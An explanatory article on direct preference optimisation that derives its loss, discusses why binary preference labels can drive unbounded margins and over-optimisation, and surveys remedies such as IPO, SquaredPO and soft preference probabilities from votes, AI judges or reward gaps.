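# Smoothed preference labels in direct preference optimisation

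## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, on pairs of outputs labelled to show which one people preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train one model to score outputs, then use trial and error to train a second model to produce outputs that score highly. DPO has the same goal but uses a single loss function, the quantity that training reduces, computed directly on the pairs.

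Developers of language models usually apply DPO late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate good answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual methods for refining a pre-trained model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 16 billion parameters that was refined with about 2.9 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then 150,000 pairs for DPO, then reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert credits DPO with opening this kind of research to groups that could not get reinforcement learning to work, though Lambert now considers it a way to get a solid model, not the best one. DPO also works on images, and *Follow-Your-Preference++*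 (2026) applies it to inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two outputs, a winner and a loser. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a forum post, the model writes two, and a reader picks one. The data set records the prompt, the winning summary and the losing summary, but not whether the reader hesitated or whether another reader would have picked the other summary. A label that records only which output won is called a binary label.

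The judge need not be a person; according to Lambert, a strong language model labels most current DPO data. Some pairs have no judge because the way they are built determines the winner. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another language model, describes a data set of pairs built to have a clear gap in quality. Each pair contains a reasoning trace from a model with 32 billion parameters, which counts as the winner, and one from a model with 0.6 billion. The Instella developers reused this data set.

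A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score an output for a prompt. Its score is a single number, the reward, written r(x, y) for prompt x and output y. People do not report rewards, they report choices, so fitting such a model requires some assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank sports teams and consumer products from head-to-head results. It makes the chance of preferring one output the logistic function of the difference in reward:

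P(winner preferred) = σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the better output should win about 73 of every 100 comparisons between the two. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. As the gap grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

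The predicted choice between two outputs depends only on the difference between their rewards, so rewards of 4 and 3 lead to the same predictions as rewards of 104 and 103. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all outputs for a given prompt therefore changes no predictions, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one pair as −log σ(reward gap). The loss is 0.31 when the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower.

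### Reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Once a reward model exists, the obvious next step is to train the generator for high reward. Without a brake, training can drift towards outputs that the reward model happens to overrate, a form of over-optimisation. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the frozen starting model, which is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to output y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The objective is then:

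maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over outputs that the model in training generates. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Beta (β) is the weight on this divergence, so an extra unit of divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least β.

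In RLHF, developers pursue this objective by sampling. The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model, and the cycle repeats. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs another network to estimate expected reward, which Liu and colleagues say adds to the computation and memory required.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

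Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sampling loop by solving the objective analytically. The steps below follow Lambert's line-by-line derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Start with the definition of the divergence. Because it is an average over the model's own outputs, it fits inside the same average as the reward, and the quantity to maximise becomes the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

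minimise: average of [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

The second term equals log exp( r(x, y)/β ), so it can go inside the first logarithm:

minimise: average of log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the reference model reweighted by reward: each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If those reweighted numbers formed a probability distribution, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, and the solution would be to set π equal to them. They do not add up to 1, however. Dividing by their total repairs that:

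Z(x) = sum over all outputs y of π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

This total is the normalising term, or partition function. Bringing it in leaves an extra −log Z(x) in the objective, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β. Nothing the model in training does can change it, so it has no bearing on which π is best. What remains is a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence:

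π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the reweighted numbers are 1.36 for A and 0.5 for B, their sum Z is 1.86, and the best model produces A with probability 0.73. That probability rises to 0.88 with β = 0.5 and exceeds 0.9999 with β = 0.1. A smaller β penalises departures from the reference model less, so the best model moves further from it for the same difference in reward.

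For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the answers exactly 100 tokens long already number 10 to the power of 500, and the sum would have to include every one. The way round this is to read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward of an output is thus β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the best model and the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every output to that prompt. The two models therefore determine the reward function up to that term. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

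When this expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, the term β log Z(x) cancels. The formula subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, and both rewards contain this term because both outputs answer the same prompt. In the toy case with β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 0.62, but their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards. The cancellation would fail if the two outputs answered different prompts, or if the assumed link between rewards and choices used anything other than the difference.

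The last step is to replace the unknown π_best with the model in training and adjust that model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same procedure used to fit a reward model, with a log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Training needs no separate reward model and generates no new outputs. The derivation does not guarantee that a finite set of pairs determines the best model. The pairs cover a tiny part of the possible outputs, and Lambert identifies the data set's coverage as a limit on DPO compared with methods that keep sampling new outputs.

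### The margin, its gradient and beta

The quantity inside the logistic function deserves a name, since every method in the later sections alters it or its target. Call it the margin, h:

h = β log( π(winner|x) / π_ref(winner|x) ) − β log( π(loser|x) / π_ref(loser|x) )

The DPO loss for one pair is then −log σ(h), and training minimises its average over the data set. Here h includes the factor β, but some published code uses h for the difference of log-ratios before it is multiplied by β, so formulas from different sources do not always match.

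A language model's log-probability for a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one pass of each model over each output gives the inputs needed. Suppose the reference model assigns the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −38, and after some training the new model assigns them −38 and −41. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, their difference is 5, and with β = 0.1 the margin h is 0.5. The model's implied preference probability σ(h) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Before training, when the two models are identical, h is 0 for every pair and the loss is 0.69, even though the reference model assigned this loser a higher probability than the winner, because the margin measures change from the reference model rather than the raw ranking. Diffusion image generators, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, do not provide such log-probabilities directly, so DPO for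 images uses differences in denoising error instead.

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(h)). The reference model is frozen, so it drops out of the gradient, and a training step on one pair changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

β × (1 − σ(h)) × [ gradient of log π(winner|x) − gradient of log π(loser|x) ]

The bracketed term pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The factor 1 − σ(h) scales this push, and is large when the model's implied preference disagrees with the label and small when it already agrees.

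| Margin h | Implied preference probability σ(h) | Loss −log σ(h) | Gradient factor 1 − σ(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The factor shrinks quickly as the margin grows but is positive at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further. The factor also depends only on h, so two pairs with the same margin get the same factor, even if all readers agreed about one and barely half agreed about the other. Lambert describes this as giving every pair equal weight, although annotators can record more than which response they preferred.

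The loss depends on the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios, so it does not fix the probability of either output. Log-ratios of −1 for the winner and −6 for the loser give the same margin as +2 and −3, but in the first case the winner has become less probable than it was at the start. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the winner's log-probability gradually fell.

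A larger β keeps the final model closer to the reference, even though β multiplies the log-ratios in the loss. For σ(h) to reach 0.95, the margin h must reach about 2.9. That takes a log-ratio difference of 29 with β = 0.1 but only 6 with β = 0.5, so at the higher setting the gradient fades while the model is still close to the reference. *Follow-Your-Preference++* describes the same behaviour for images, where a large β strengthens the regularisation and dampens preference learning. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while the Instella developers set 5.0. These values do not transfer well between recipes, since the best β depends on the model and the data.

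With a binary label, the DPO loss rewards only the recorded winner, as if the probability of preferring it were 1. Geometric DPO, proposed for language models in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta and colleagues, 2024), replaces the binary label with a preference probability. SmPO-Diffusion, proposed in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does the same for image generators.

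## Why one binary label per pair can push a model too far

Researchers use "over-optimisation" for two problems that can arise when DPO trains on binary labels. The margin can keep growing, because a larger margin always lowers the loss, and the model's outputs can get worse while the loss improves. These problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. A very large margin does no obvious harm on a pair where everyone agrees on the better response, and outputs can get worse while margins stay modest. From here on, "over-optimisation" means the decline in output quality, and "unbounded margin" means the continued growth of the margin.

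Researchers knew about the decline in quality before DPO existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for language models trained against a reward model. Because human labels cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a language model against them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score being optimised kept rising. The fall was smaller with more comparisons and larger reward models.

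The gold model always marked the output with the higher score as the winner, so the labels did not show how close the two scores were. Quality fell even though there was no disagreement between raters.

DPO has no separate reward model, so what keeps improving is its own training loss. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) define over-optimisation in terms of this loss: lowering it further need not improve the model's outputs, and can make them worse than those of the model that training started from. They add that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, because it is only loosely related to the quality of new outputs.

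### How a label treated as certain defeats the penalty

The best-known argument connecting binary labels to the unbounded margin comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). Its three premises concern the label, the loss and the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

A small sample can make a preference look more certain than it is. Suppose 80% of people would prefer output A to output B. If the data set records one person's choice, the observed preference is 1 or 0, never 0.8. Adding raters reduces the problem slowly. Three raters would all pick A 51% of the time, and ten would still all pick A 11% of the time.

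Next comes the loss. For a pair in which a share p of the labels favours the winner, the average DPO loss is:

L(h) = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the margin h is σ(h) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(h) = p, or h = log( p / (1 − p) ). This margin is 1.39 for p = 0.8 and 4.60 for p = 0.99. For p = 1, no finite margin minimises the loss, because the logistic function never reaches 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.996 takes about as much extra margin as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73.

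Raising β keeps the model closer to the reference when the best margin is finite. A margin of 1.39, for example, requires a difference of log-ratios of 13.9 at β = 0.1 but only 2.8 at β = 0.5. With p = 1, however, the best margin is infinite, which requires an infinite difference at any β. The best model then gives the losing response a probability of zero, even if the developer sets β very high.

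RLHF starts from the same labels, and a reward model that fitted them perfectly would also need infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted, so its scores stay finite and the penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

A test of the argument used a toy problem with three possible outputs and one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to A at every penalty strength tested.

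Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the preference probability itself, where DPO in effect maximises its log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. The resulting loss for one pair is:

( difference of log-ratios − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ is the penalty strength, the counterpart of β. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5. The worked example in the previous section, with log-ratios of +2 for the winner and −3 for the loser, has a difference of exactly 5, so IPO would not change that difference, while DPO would keep increasing it. Suppose there are only two outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and everyone prefers the first. The optimal model under IPO then produces the first with probability 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. The optimal model under DPO produces it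 with probability 1 in all three cases.

Basic IPO limits the margin without accounting for how strongly people preferred the winner. If each pair has one label, a pair that readers disagreed on gets the same target as one they agreed on. Conservative DPO and the soft-label version of IPO set a different target for each pair.

### Ten raters who split 7 to 3

Binary labels make the best margin infinite only when all the labels kept for a pair agree. Suppose ten people each give a binary answer about which of two summaries is better, and seven choose the first. If the data set keeps all ten answers, the pair appears seven times with the first summary as the winner and three times with the second. The best margin is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which gives an implied preference probability of 0.7. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the three dissenting answers are lost and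 the best margin is infinite.

| Margin h in favour of the first summary | Average loss, all ten labels | Loss, majority label only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 0.002 |

With all ten labels, a margin of 2 already gives a higher loss than no training. The three dissenting labels push back harder as the margin grows, so β again controls the best difference of log-ratios, which is 8.5 for β = 0.1 and 1.7 for β = 0.5. IPO also benefits, because three of the ten labels pull towards −5 and lower its target from 5 to 2 at τ = 0.1.

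The problem comes from collecting only one binary answer per pair, or from collecting several and discarding the minority, not from binary answers themselves. If only one of these ten raters labels the pair, there is also a 30% chance that the less popular summary is recorded as the winner, and the DPO loss then favours an unlimited margin for it.

### What shared parameters change

The argument so far assumes that each pair has its own margin, which training can adjust without changing the others. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) make this explicit by assuming that no output appears in more than one pair and that every output has its own parameter. They prove that the difference of log-ratios then goes to infinity for every pair and every β, though they note that a larger β can slow its growth.

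Real models do not have a separate parameter for each output. An update that makes one polite answer more probable also affects other polite answers, including some that lost their comparisons. At the opposite extreme, a model must give the same margin to thousands of similar pairs, in each of which 70% of people would prefer the more popular response. If one rater labels each pair, about 70% of the labels favour the more popular response, and the best shared margin is 0.85, the same as if many people had rated a single pair.

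Majority voting still distorts the result in this setting, but only by a finite amount. If nine people rate each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, about 90% of the labels agree, and the best shared margin rises from 0.85 to 2.2. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) contains a similar general result for logistic regression, the statistical method that the DPO loss resembles. Estimates made from every label converge to the true values as data accumulate, while majority voting inflates them by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters.

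Large language models lie somewhere between these extremes. Fisch and colleagues argue that practice is closer to the extreme they describe, because a model has billions of parameters, far more than the preference pairs can constrain, and most pairs have only one or a few labels. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, so the margins stay finite. The proof describes the limit that minimising the loss moves a model towards, but experiments are needed to show how close the model gets and whether its outputs become worse during training.

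### Measuring the decline in quality

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, carried out the founding measurement for DPO and its relatives. They used a data set of 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and three models from the Pythia family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning and then one epoch of preference training, which is one pass through the data. They repeated this with seven values of β and three losses, written here in terms of the margin h:

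- DPO: −log σ(h)
- IPO: (h − 1)², which differs from the form above only in the scale of its target
- SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration: max(0, 1 − h)

Each model summarised 256 held-out posts at four points during training and again at the end. The win rate was the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the data set. The researchers also measured each model's KL divergence from the reference model.

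Plotted against that divergence, the win rate formed a hump for all three losses. Moving away from the reference model helped up to a point, and moving further made the summaries worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, and larger models held up better. IPO was less prone to decline than DPO or SLiC, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted here:

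quality = d × (a − b log d)

In this formula, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. The evidence for the hump is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact equation.

With small values of β, most runs at the largest size peaked after only a quarter of the epoch. By then the model had seen no pair more than once, so repeated fitting of individual labels is unlikely to explain the decline that followed. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs was closely related to the win rate.

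SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, so it doesn't favour infinite margins, yet SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO. Removing the incentive to increase the margin beyond a finite value was evidently not enough to protect quality. IPO also has a finite target, but it penalises margins that overshoot it, and this did help, at least in the largest model.

A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so individual points on these curves are noisy. But the pattern recurs across many runs, and the researchers saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma 2, on a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness. They established the decline, but they did not vary how much raters agreed, so they could not measure how much of it comes from overconfident labels.

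### Winners that become less probable

Several explanations of over-optimisation would still apply if every pair were labelled with its exact preference probability. Most start from the fact that the DPO loss does not fix the probability of either output. If both probabilities fall, outputs that nobody compared must become more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example in which a prompt has three possible outputs and the data set contains two labels. The first output is preferred to the second in one label, and the second to the first in the other. Because the two labels conflict, the best margin between these outputs is 0. A model can reach the minimum loss by splitting its probability evenly between them, but also by giving almost all of it to the third output, about which the data contain no information.

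Some decline in the winners' probability is normal, so a decline by itself is weak evidence of damage. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winners first, and it then produces texts much like them. Any movement away from this reference model lowers the probability of such texts on average. In the summarisation runs, the win rate rose as the winners' probability began to fall and dropped only after that probability had fallen further.

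Fisch and colleagues show how pushing too far can do harm, using a model that ignores word order. Suppose the winner is "the cat sat quietly" and the loser is "the cat sat loudly". The two differ only in the last word, so training favours "quietly" and shifts probability towards texts such as "quietly quietly quietly quietly". The winner's probability falls fastest when the two outputs are similar. Real language models take word order into account, so this example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how they will behave.

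Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the fall in probability to the shape of the KL penalty. Write t for an output's new probability divided by its old one. Each output contributes t log t to the penalty, weighted by its old probability, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so the total penalty is still lowest when nothing changes. But they prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the outputs in the data set. In the best solutions to that problem, these outputs have at most 37% of their old probability if some output outside the data set has at least as high a reward.

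Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty whose lowest point is at t = 1, with the same binary labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its output with that of the starting model:

| Epochs of training | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the winners that became less probable in the first epoch kept falling in every later epoch, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Changing the penalty prevented most of this continued decline, even though the labels were just as overconfident. The test was narrow, though. SquaredPO barely improved on the starting model at any stage, so it avoided a decline in a setting where there was little to gain. The researchers also used a β of 0.01, which only weakly limits how far the model can move from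 the reference model.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, offer a related diagnosis that goes back to the derivation of DPO. When the normalising term Z(x) cancels, any pressure to keep the total probability of the two outputs steady goes with it. In their example, the reference model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training uses a single label that prefers B to A. Two possible results show the problem:

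| | A | B | C | Margin for B over A (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total of A and B falls | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Total of A and B stays at 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows. Replacing the binary label with a preference probability of 0.73 would make 0.98 the ideal margin and stop the margin from growing further, but the loss would still be equal in both rows. The model could still end up producing C, which nobody rated, 70% of the time.

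Im and colleagues add a term that penalises changes in the combined probability of the two outputs, adjusted for length. They also length-normalise the DPO loss itself. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the two changes together raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to instructions, by more than 20% in relative terms, and scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%. They also found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the fall in probability. Most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5, while the one that fell most in a response typically dropped by about 10. This helps explain how a model can write better answers even as the recorded winners become less probable.

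### Errors that remain with perfect labels

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even without the labelling problem. The paper assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the loss contains the true preference probability of every pair. The failure arises because DPO's derivation assumes a model that can represent any distribution over outputs, while a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs. When the model cannot represent the true rewards, DPO fits the nearest ones it can represent, and which ones are nearest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

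In their example, three outputs have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter. Raising it makes the first output more probable and the second less probable by the same factor. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first output and the third, and the first should win 73% of them. DPO raises the parameter to match that rate, which makes the second output, the best of the three, less probable. With β = 10, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97, even though the margin on the common pair is finite and correct. RLHF with the true rewards would lower the parameter.

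The example is deliberately extreme, and the theory covers models that stay close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues use the theory to derive a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss. Even so, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did when they tuned language models.

Lack of data is another cause. Barla and colleagues observe that both RLHF and DPO treat an estimated reward as exact. An output that scores slightly higher than another, but on much less evidence, is a poor choice, and neither method accounts for this. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and favours outputs to which all of them assign reasonably high probability. It improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

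PEPO addresses uncertainty about what the preference is, which is different from disagreement between people. If a thousand raters split evenly over two summaries, the preference is known precisely to be 0.5. A single preference probability doesn't distinguish this case from one where nobody has compared the summaries and 0.5 is only a guess.

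## What a preference probability records and what it loses

A preference probability, p, replaces the record that one output won with an estimate of how often it would win. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the true value, p*, as the chance that a person drawn at random from a chosen population would prefer a given output after seeing the prompt and both outputs. The output more likely to be preferred usually counts as the winner, so p runs from 0.5 to 1.

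The definition of p* includes both the population of raters and the question they are asked. For two logos, p* might be 0.8 among designers and 0.5 among their customers, and it could change again if the raters judged legibility instead of appeal.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses a narrower definition, in which p* comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, each output has one true reward, the same for everybody, and people disagree only because their choices are partly random. The two definitions are interchangeable for a single pair, since any probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap, but they differ when one model has to fit many pairs.

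Estimates are calibrated if people prefer the winner in 70% of the pairs assigned 0.7, and likewise at every other value. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates after sorting the predictions into bins. Calibrated estimates can still be wrong about individual pairs, because errors can cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. If half the pairs in a data set have a p* of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, a method that assigns 0.7 to every pair is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate the clear pairs from the contested ones.

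### Counting votes

The most direct source of a preference probability is a set of votes on the same pair. The share of voters who chose the winner is the obvious estimate, but it is too extreme when there are few voters. Votes of 3-0 and 30-0 both give a share of 1, so the best margin is infinite, as it is with a binary label. Naming the winner after the count also biases the share upwards. If a population is evenly split and three people vote, the majority side holds 75% of the votes on average.

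Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, short for vote-based preference optimisation, use a Bayesian estimate instead. Before seeing any votes, they assume that the probability follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, which treats both outputs alike. With c = 1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After v₁ votes for the first output and v₂ for the second, the distribution becomes Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c), and its mean is the preference probability:

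p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

This has the same effect as adding c imaginary votes to each side. If the starting assumption is correct, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the Beta distribution, which measures how uncertain the probability remains.

| Votes | Share for the first output | VPO estimate, c = 1 | Remaining uncertainty |
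|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3-0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 30-0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 7-3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 15-14 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 101-9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 500-500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The estimator distinguishes a 3-0 vote from a 30-0 vote, as it should. But only the mean enters the training loss, so training treats a pair with no votes the same as a pair with a thousand evenly divided votes.

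The estimate can be miscalibrated if the starting assumption is wrong. Where most pairs are clear-cut, a 3-0 vote should give a probability above 0.80. A larger problem is that the votes may not come from people comparing the two responses. One of the two data sets in the VPO experiments consists of Reddit comments, where a comment's vote count is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. If one comment has 101 points and another has 9, the readers who voted may never have compared them. Some may have upvoted both, and a comment that more people see has more chances to collect points. The resulting 0.91 measures relative popularity, which is related to, but different from, the chance of winning a direct comparison.

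The other data set, UltraFeedback, has no voters. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and Cho and colleagues used 2 to the power of the score as the number of votes. Scores of 8 and 6 become 256 and 64 votes, so p is 0.80. At high scores the formula is nearly the logistic function of 0.69 times the score gap, so it converts a reward gap into a probability using a scale that nobody fitted to human choices. Models trained on these rough probabilities still did better than DPO in most comparisons, so a probability does not have to be exact to be useful.

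### Reading an AI judge's token probabilities

Collecting many votes on every pair is expensive, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes a way to simulate them with a language model, PaLM 2-L. The researchers gave it the prompt and both outputs, followed by a phrase such as "The more preferable output is:". They then read off the log-probabilities, s₁ and s₂, that the model assigned to the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" as the next word:

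p = exp(s₁) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) )

Exponentiating a log-probability gives the probability, so p is the first token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. If the judge gives "(1)" a probability of 0.6 and "(2)" a probability of 0.2, with the rest on other words, p is 0.75. The researchers then swapped the order of the two outputs, repeated the calculation and averaged the results. If the same output gets 0.65 after the swap, the final p is 0.70.

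The outputs are swapped because language models often favour an output for its position. Averaging over the two orders removes a constant position bias but also hides it. A judge that gives 0.9 to whichever output comes first averages 0.5, the same as a judge that rates the outputs equally good.

The formula measures how the judge divides its probability between two tokens. Ordinary language-model training does not tie that division to the share of people who would choose each output. On the popular data sets, PaLM 2-L's labels clustered between 0.95 and 1. The researchers had to build more closely matched pairs to get enough moderate values, and they left labels from human votes to future work.

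Li and colleagues measured the calibration of this kind of judge on 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. The expected calibration error was 0.13 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dividing the judge's token scores by one constant, fitted on separate data, reduced the errors to 0.08 and 0.15. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate probabilities gave errors of 0.09 and 0.10 and also raised agreement with the majority verdict, from 81% to 87% for Gemma and from 74% to 86% for Qwen. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so these figures compare small models with a larger model's simulation of people. The error relative to real people could be smaller or larger.

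Even if a judge is well calibrated, a reward model fitted to its verdicts can go wrong when the judge's errors correlate with some feature of the outputs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that calibration only limits a judge's average error among pairs with the same stated probability. If a judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones, and the two errors cancel out at every stated probability, its calibration error is zero, but a model trained on its labels learns to write longer answers.

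### Converting a reward gap

A preference probability can also come from the Bradley-Terry formula, which passes the gap between a reward model's scores for the two outputs through the logistic function. The formula needs no votes on the pair, so it works for any pair the reward model can score, including newly generated ones. The result estimates how often the people whose choices trained the reward model would prefer the winner. That estimate depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on how well the reward model generalises to new pairs.

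A single reward can't be read as a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration step for anyone who needs a probability. The gap between two rewards gives a preference probability p, but only if the rewards are on the right scale. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged but turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises p from 0.73 to 0.88. Training on majority labels stretches the scale, and regularising the reward model shrinks it.

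One repair is to fit the scale to human choices. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this for scores from an AI judge, multiplying the score gap by one fitted number before applying the logistic function. Comparisons that people called a tie have no winner, so the researchers left them out of the fit and counted them as 0.5 only as a check. They then applied the fitted formula to every pair, including near-ties. A single multiplier can correct general overconfidence, but it can't correct a reward model that is overconfident about portraits and underconfident about landscapes.

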